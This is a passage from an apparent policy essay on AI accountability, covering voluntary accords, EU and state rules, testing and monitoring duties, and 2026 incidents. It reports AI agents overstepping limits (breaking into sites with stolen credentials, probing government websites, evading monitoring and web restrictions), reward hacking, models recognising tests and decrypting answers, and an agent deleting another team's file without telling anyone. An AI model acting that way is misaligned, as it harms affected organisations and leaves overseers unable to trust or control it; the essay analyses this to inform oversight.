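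In the United States, some companies have also voluntarily promised outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

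The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

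Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so even if a company hires one in December, it is unclear when anyone will see an audit. The pledges are also voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's advantage over the Illinois law is that the auditor should assess whether the controls work, which is more useful than checking whether the company has followed its own plan.

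### Which duties have a forum?

The advance duties differ greatly when measured against Bovens's definition of accountability, with its forum that can ask questions and its possible consequences.

| Arrangement | Who can question the developer? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for systemic-risk models | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model | A large fine, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
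| EU rules for high-risk systems, once they apply | National authorities or the AI Office, which can demand files and logs | A large fine, or an order to correct or withdraw the system |
| State safety frameworks and transparency reports | Readers have no right to an answer; an attorney general can investigate and sue | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
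| State incident reports | The receiving agency reviews them, with few express powers to ask for more | A fine for failing to report |
| Illinois audit | The auditor | A public report; the attorney general can seek a fine for breaches |
| White House Accord | The company's auditor and board committee | Whatever the board decides |

The AI Office is the only outside body in the table that already has strong powers both to question developers of general-purpose models and to punish them. The state laws mainly require developers to publish information, and a court case is unlikely. Bad publicity can still influence a company that depends on its reputation, but journalists can only ask about what the company has disclosed or an employee has leaked.

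The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the serious argument that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. The speed of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, since a test that was useful in 2025 may be pointless now. It is a weaker reason to deny officials the power to ask follow-up questions, which don't go out of date in the same way.

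None of the three states lets the patient herself act as the forum that the developer must answer to. The Illinois law requires a transparency report to give the public a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply. The law also gives her no new right to sue over a breach, though she keeps her existing claims for compensation.

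## Can duties fixed in advance cover a system that behaves in unexpected ways?

When the EU's rules for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to identify known or reasonably foreseeable risks. If those rules had covered the hospital's agent, its developer might not have listed deleting a backup as a risk, because it had never seen the agent do that. The company would then have done the assessment the law required, and the patient would still have received the wrong drug.

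### The objection to risk assessments

In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) criticize the AI Act because they think AI systems are becoming too autonomous and unpredictable for advance risk assessments to be sufficient. They also repeat the criticism that companies cannot predict how a system will affect people's fundamental rights, as the Act asks them to do. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar limit in algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers judge a new technology by the effects they anticipate.

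Developers also use the list to decide what to test, what to warn customers about and what their monitoring staff should look for, so an omission affects all of these. If deleted backups aren't on the list, a company can carry out every later step properly and still miss the problem. A risk assessment that looks thorough may even increase the danger, because it gives a hospital a reason to grant the agent wider permissions. Writing a complete list gets harder as systems become more capable, because the people writing it have only past accidents to learn from.

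Noto La Diega and Bezerra want to rely more on liability. A court doesn't need a list of possible harms, because it hears the case after the harm has occurred. They lean towards strict liability, which the argument requires because a negligence claim also depends on what the developer should have foreseen.

Risk assessments can miss behavior that nobody foresaw, but many advance duties don't start from a list of risks. A building code can require fire exits without anyone predicting what will start the fire. Ulgen, in *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, treats unpredictability as a reason to impose duties early. Ulgen borrows the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Regulators can apply the principle by restricting a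 technology without banning it. For example, a regulator could forbid AI agents to delete medical records irreversibly, even if it had no theory of why an agent might do so.

### Testing to a stated standard

Some duties govern how a developer works. The most important of these is to test the system to a standard that the developer or regulator wrote beforehand.

Computer scientists study whether a model is robust, meaning that it behaves as expected in likely, unlikely, abnormal and hostile conditions. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers must define rigorously what they expect in order to do this. That helps with risks nobody imagined, because the developer describes what the system should do and counts any other behavior as a failure.

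The description for the hospital's agent could be short: after a clean-up, at least one copy of every patient record must remain in the main database and another in the backups. The developer could make a realistic copy of a hospital's files, run the agent on it several thousand times and have an ordinary program compare the files before and after. This test would catch an agent that deleted backups, whether it mistook them for duplicates or did so for a reason no engineer had thought of.

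A regulator could require the developer to set the pass mark before testing, test the agent with the same tools and permissions that customers will give it, and let an outsider repeat some of the tests. The regulator could then check the records without predicting anything about the model.

Developers still have to imagine what could go wrong when they design tests. The agent deleted the database because it was short of storage, so the developer would have learned little about that failure from thousands of successful runs with plenty of free space. A test that counts surviving records would also miss an agent that copied them to a stranger's server. Some good behaviour, such as a chatbot responding well to a distressed teenager, is hard to define at all and can't be checked by counting files.

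### Watching, stopping and withdrawing

A developer can keep logs, watch for trouble and switch a system off without knowing what the trouble will be. These duties matter most for systems that change after release. *From Bench to Bedside* describes 2025 draft guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discusses plans for detecting drift in the data a device encounters in real use and for responding to safety problems.

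Some evidence suggests that monitoring can work for AI agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects cases in which agents misbehaved during tests or real work. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

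METR adds that the monitoring has to be applied by somebody, and in 2026 companies were slow to notice some of their own agents breaking into outside systems. The collection is also unavoidably biased, because an agent that successfully wiped its logs would be less likely to appear in it.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which often gives monitors plenty of evidence. An automated monitor that read the hospital agent's reasoning might have noticed the plan to delete the backups. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Kunvar Thaman that the model gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which it cheated. In the other 28%, a monitor would have to judge from the actions alone.

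Speed is a more serious limit on a duty to watch the system. An agent can delete a hospital's database in seconds, so a log that somebody reads the next morning will do more to protect other hospitals than that one. A duty to watch therefore works best alongside a duty to slow down actions that can't be undone. For example, the developer could hold deleted files for 30 days or keep one set of backups where the agent can't reach them.

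A regulator's power to withdraw a model also depends on who has copies of the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and an order to withdraw the model would achieve little. Regulators who want to rely on this power have to consider before the release whether withdrawal would still work afterward.

Vague promises to monitor a system are easy to keep, so the duty should include a number. The developer might promise to suspend the agent if users have to restore more than one in every 10,000 files it deletes. The developer wouldn't have to know why the rate had risen before suspending the agent.

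### Approving a range of future changes

A regulator can approve one fixed version of a learning system and require a new application for every update, which delays improvements and corrections, or it can let the developer change the system freely, in which case the approval soon applies to a version that has since been replaced. The FDA has a compromise called a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get permission for certain future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The plan is optional, and the device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the changes.

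The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The manufacturer describes a small number of specific changes. It must be able to test each one, and none may take the device beyond its intended use. It also states whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at some sites.
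2. It writes a protocol for making the changes. This covers where new data will come from, how to keep test data separate from training data, how well a new version must perform, and how users will hear about it.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and can ask for revisions. If the two sides can't agree, it may authorise the device without the plan.
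5. Later, the manufacturer makes a change. If the plan covers it and the new version meets the targets in the protocol, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.
6. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Altering the plan itself generally does.

In one FDA example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers while a doctor uses it with a special drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster as long as its accuracy doesn't fall below a stated level. After retraining, the system is 20% faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan didn't include that change, which could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

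Manufacturers use these plans, but not widely. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency cleared or approved in 2024 (16.7%) had one. One plan covers Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version of Fibresolve had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in the retraining. The developer also had to check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

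The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The Act normally requires a new assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning, the provider can decide in advance how the system and its performance may change, describe those changes in the technical file, and explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements. The first assessment then covers those changes, and they don't count as substantial modifications. The provider must have the system assessed again if it changes in a way the provider didn't plan and the change affects its compliance or intended purpose. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs.

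| | FDA change control plan | AI Act rule for systems that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk systems |
| Who approves the range of changes | The FDA | For most stand-alone systems, the provider itself; for many systems inside regulated products, an independent body |
| What happens outside the range | A new application, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new assessment, if the change affects compliance or the intended purpose |
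| Status in December 2026 | In use | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products |

It matters who approves the range. Under the FDA's scheme, a manufacturer has to persuade an official that its range is narrow enough, whereas most providers of stand-alone systems in the EU will judge this themselves, though an authority could challenge the file later.

Both schemes limit how a system changes, but neither can guarantee how a given version behaves. The hospital's agent might have deleted the backups on its first night, before anyone had changed anything. Such a plan could have let the developer release updates that helped the agent find duplicates faster, while requiring a new application before the agent got permission to touch backups.

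It's unclear how well this approach would suit a general-purpose model. A regulator can tell when a change takes an imaging device beyond its intended use, but a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses, and one round of training can affect all of them. A plan for such a model would probably have to limit its abilities and permissions instead, for example by requiring a new review if it becomes much better at breaking into computers. The FDA is working on a smaller version of this problem. In August it asked for comments on how to assess, test and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion as "competency-based".

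### Measuring what nobody can predict

Behaviour that is unpredictable in a single case can still have a measurable rate. A car insurer, for example, can estimate how many customers will crash this year without knowing which ones. Researchers now publish such rates for the behaviour of AI agents.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of "reward hacking", or cheating to complete a task. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary that it should have respected. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios, records the share of runs in which it cheats and averages the results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.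 These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario that closely resembles the hospital's accident, someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. In one run, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone. A developer that releases a file-clearing agent after December 2026 will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected this kind of mistake.

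In 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, a customer should expect about 8 cases of cheating from the best model and 628 from the worst. Even at the best model's rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is about 55% if the runs are independent (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

### What a regulator could do with the number

A regulator could use these rates to compare models and keep the worst ones out of jobs where cheating could hurt people. It could demand an explanation if a new version cheated more often than the old one, or require extra safeguards above a certain rate. It could do all this without knowing why the models cheat, but it would have to account for the margin of error. According to Faisal, the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its 4.1% is clearly better than Grok 4.7's 50.9% but may not be much better than a score of 5% or 6%.

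A regulator couldn't assume that a system's measured rate of cheating would be the same in a hospital. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Someone who tested the agents alone could therefore badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team. The regulator would need a rate for the setting in which the customer will use them.

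The wording of a task can matter just as much. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition saying that "your own ability" meant the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. A model that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of five attempts, but the drop is too large to be luck. Some of what researchers record as cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

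Published rates also depend on what the testers detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise presents its figures as what its tool detected and warns against reading them as absolute claims about any model.

A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. A model that cheats on one task in a hundred by skipping a step is less worrying than one that cheats on one in a thousand by attacking a server. AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

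The rarest failures are the hardest to measure. If a system completes *n* independent runs without failing, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that an agent wipes a database less than once in 1,000 runs, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and to show that it does so less than once in a million, about three million. An automated test may be able to run a file-clearing agent that many times, but testers can't do the same for a disaster that depends on conditions nobody knows how to recreate. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a good test score as evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

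### Models that recognise the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2025 and probably better at recognizing tests.

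*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model sometimes behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more if it didn't. So part of the improvement may have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

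A model that recognises a test can also cheat on it. MIRI cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was answering questions that require long web searches. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model suspected it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and found and decrypted the answers. Here, recognising the test made the model look more capable than it was, while in Schoen's study it made a model look safer.

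In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Measurements of the cars' emissions on the road had exposed the cheating, and the EU later added road tests to its laboratory ones. The equivalent for AI is to measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 0.1% of tests and 2% of real clean-ups, the gap shows that the test is unreliable. The developer can then suspend the agent without proving that it recognised the test.

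This comparison only works for failures that are tolerable when they happen to customers. If a model helps people make weapons only when it detects no signs of testing, waiting for real use to reveal the problem would be too dangerous. For harms that severe, a regulator would have to rely more on limiting what the model can access and on researchers who examine its internal workings.

### Human overseers who miss errors

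Legislators often deal with unpredictable machines by requiring a person to supervise them. In theory, the person can notice a mistake that nobody foresaw.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system affected 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograams with a suggested category for each, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 45%. These specialists were examining the evidence themselves, so a hospital technician who approves an agent's list of 4,000 deletions probably does no better.

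*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Green fears that the policies give agencies cover for using faulty tools, and proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before relying on it.

The AI Act tries to address this problem by requiring that a high-risk system's overseers be trained and able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. Experience clearly helped in the mammography study, but not enough. A regulator could go further and measure overseers' error rates as it would those of any other part of the system. Airports already do something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many the screeners spot. A hospital could occasionally add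 a real backup to the list of files awaiting deletion and see whether the technician objects. If she misses half of them, the hospital shouldn't count her approval as a safeguard.

The safest design would leave less for her to notice. If an ordinary program blocked the deletion of any backup until she approved it, she would only have to read one question instead of a list of 4,000 files.

### When few companies publish what a law requires

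New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of whether companies carry out duties fixed in advance at all. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

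These figures suggest poor compliance, but nobody knows how many of the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer with no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. The investigators couldn't tell from outside which explanation applied, and called the result "null compliance".

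New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found this enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

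The required audit is also narrow, measuring only differences in how a tool treats applicants by race and sex. An employer could comply fully and learn nothing about how the tool treats disabled people. The law has the same weakness as a list of risks, because lawmakers had to choose the harm in advance.

Much of this failure came from how the city wrote and enforced its law, and rules for frontier AI can avoid some of it. Anyone can estimate whether a model exceeds a computing-power threshold, but only an employer knows how much its managers rely on a hiring tool. Illinois will also require large developers to register with the state, so officials there will know whose documents are missing. So few companies train frontier models that a small office could read everything they file, whereas New York City has a huge number of employers. Whether officials check compliance more carefully than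 the city's department did will depend on their staff and budget, which a statute cannot guarantee by listing what developers must publish.

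## How were developers held responsible when AI agents intruded on websites in 2026?

By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their AI models had hacked into other organisations, mostly during tests, as Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Some agents had also misused government websites. Unlike the hospital in the earlier example, which lost its records and where a patient nearly died, the government agencies seem to have lost almost nothing. Their cases are useful because AI agents really did misbehave, but hardly anyone was left with a loss to sue over.

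### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On 17 June 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) think the agents were comparing the numbers of school counsellors and bullied pupils in different states, because the requests match a question in a public set of research tasks for testing AI models. If so, nobody had asked the agents to hack anything, but they still made one crude, failed attempt to get past the site's normal limits.

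The department learned of the attempt 100 days later, on 25 September, from Transluce, the research lab that published the findings of Cable and colleagues. The department then checked its systems and found no effect on its website or databases.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that day that its agents had taken publicly available information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. OpenAI found this during a review of its models' unexpected behaviour. It saw no sign that the agents had used SEC passwords, reached private information or changed anything. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, add that the agents had gained access in unauthorised ways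 over the summer.

Transluce published its full findings on 30 September. Agents had also probed websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states, sometimes breaking the sites' usage rules. Transluce found no case of the agents obtaining non-public information.

The researchers were cautious about saying whose agents these were. In the Education Department case, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of them matched the question about bullying. The tag suggests the agents were OpenAI's, but anyone could have added it. In May and June, agents looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 also tried crude attacks on Library and Archives Canada. Their methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

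### Anthropic's visa applications

Anthropic had already disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. Two of the three organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

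On 8 October Anthropic contacted the State Department about 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). An official said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised. Separately, police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

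Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on their own web access. Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier.

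### Who asked for an account?

Members of Congress were among the first to ask OpenAI to explain itself. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter about new evidence that the company's agents had evaded its safeguards and monitoring more extensively than it had disclosed. The office also objected to OpenAI's reported restriction of an independent audit. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation. OpenAI was not legally required to answer Blumenthal's letter, though a congressional committee can subpoena a company.

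Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI was reviewing how its agents used the internet during training and testing. The company said most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research in which agents consulted government sites as authoritative sources. This explains why an agent would visit the Education Department's website, but not why an agent looking up school statistics would try to get past the site's limits, which is the question a forum would most want answered.

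Outsiders had few ways to check such answers. In OpenAI's most serious incident, one of its systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials to get information for a task. Fortune (2026) asked why outside investigators had no access to the internal model largely responsible, and why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the investigation of a crash. The comparison is apt because air-crash investigators have legal powers and don't need the manufacturer's permission.

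Outside scrutiny helped uncover at least one intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, missed some tests in which the model could reach the internet. The company discovered the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

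That is a much fuller account than most companies give, but Anthropic still decided what to search for and how serious each result was. According to the government, Anthropic did not discover the incidents it reported in October until late September, after it had published the results of that larger search.

### Did the law require a report?

In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had never publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways it didn't want. It also said that AI developers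 had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident.

These incidents probably fell below the legal standard. California's law, the only state law in force, covers a near miss only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Blumenthal's allegation that agents evaded OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to meeting this condition, but a failed attempt to collect school statistics does little to show such a risk. The visa applications would not have met the EU's definition of a serious incident either.

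By the end of September, OpenAI had introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" conduct. Anthropic said it was trying to publish such reports more often. Both companies could still choose what to include in them.

### The statement of 9 October

The federal government tried to take away some of that choice. President Trump had set up a task force to oversee AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 9 October, after hearing from Anthropic, its leaders issued a statement demanding that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with law enforcement, repair any damage and put in safeguards against a repeat. They wrote that this "notification and remediation process is not optional".

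However, the statement cites no statute. It doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or name a penalty. Curi and colleagues note that the government left the means of enforcement unclear. The statement refers to the task force's memorandum of understanding with the companies, but the White House Accord the companies had signed in September was voluntary.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules. The government had already ordered companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems, but had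 not yet built a system for receiving the reports. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, was to build it.

The task force may count as a forum in Bovens's sense even without a named penalty, because its leaders have influence that a single senator lacks. Andrew Ferguson, for example, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. The statement warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but it announced no penalty for Anthropic, which waited until 8 October to report incidents it found in late September.

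The task force also wanted Anthropic to be fully open with the public. Anthropic's report didn't name the affected organisations, because doing so could expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving out technical details, but a company that decides alone which names to withhold also controls how much outsiders can check. The public learned from officials about the visa applications and the police tip.

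The clearest practical consequence came from Anthropic itself, which cut web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). In July, it had announced the suspension of only those tests of hacking ability that might reach the public internet. Its model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after that suspension. A regulator reviewing the July correction might have asked which other tests still had live web access.

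### Could anyone sue?

Victims must show harm to claim compensation, and most of these victims would struggle to do so. The Education Department found no effect on its systems, and the State Department did not process the applications. Officials presumably spent time investigating, but that is a purely economic loss, so a negligence claim would probably fail.

The hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is more generous in this respect because it lets some victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion, though usually only if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face, whose own servers an agent broke into, would be much more likely to reach that amount than the owner of an abandoned wiki.

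The claimant would also have to show whose agent it was. The SEC and the State Department could do this easily, because the developers have admitted the agents were theirs. The Education Department would have to rely on the tag and the pattern of requests unless OpenAI confirmed Transluce's account. That might be enough in a civil case. Library and Archives Canada would have a much weaker case, since even the researchers who found the attacks won't confidently name a company. The best evidence would be the developer's logs, but a claimant can normally demand those only after suing somebody.

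Many victims wouldn't look for evidence because they wouldn't know about the intrusion. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure didn't know about the intrusions, so their ability to sue Anthropic depended on a letter from Anthropic itself.

Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. The second question hardly arises in internal tests, because the developer is also the user. It chose the task and gave the agent its tools, so there is no separate user to blame. Anthropic could try to share responsibility for the July intrusions with its testing partner, but it said publicly that it took full responsibility.

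### Whose intention counts?

Criminal law is difficult to apply for a different reason: the hacking statute refers to people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official whom Tucker interviewed, sees no sign that the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that runs it.

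Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor of computer crimes, is less sure that the companies are safe from prosecution. He says the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. But under the hacking statute, even recklessly causing damage is a crime only if someone intentionally entered a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person had that intention, unless a court accepted the agent's conduct as enough.

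Negligence doesn't require intent, and the companies' defence against it weakened during the year. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", which was plausible in July. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published examples of agents misusing the live internet, so any company that tested agents there had good reason to expect some of them to do the same.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. This is an argument about negligence, because the owner's fault is leaving the cage unlocked. Under strict liability, the owner would be liable even if the cage had been securely locked. Under either rule, nobody can recover damages until the tiger injures someone.

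### The administration's preference for liability

The Trump administration has nevertheless made liability central to its AI safety policy. Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Like former AI czar Sacks, Bessent prefers existing law to new rules. He also opposed the exemption from liability that he said AI companies were asking for. Trump has gone further and suggested that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

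This policy is attractive because officials don't have to predict how models will misbehave or decide which precautions developers should take. They can leave both to companies that don't want to pay damages.

But some legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity law and product liability law may both be too weak for the government to act in cases involving these agents, and Weil shares their doubts. Others, such as Zweiback, think prosecutors can already use some existing laws. This disagreement will probably continue until a court decides a case.

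Trump's officials have described a narrower policy than his remark suggests. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, but shouldn't punish those who lawfully create something that a criminal later alters. By that test the FBI would have little reason to pursue OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither company built its models to break into government websites. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, but that leaves open whether an unintended intrusion violates it.

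Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents would settle part of this question, but it would do less about conduct that compromised no system, such as filling in a public visa form.

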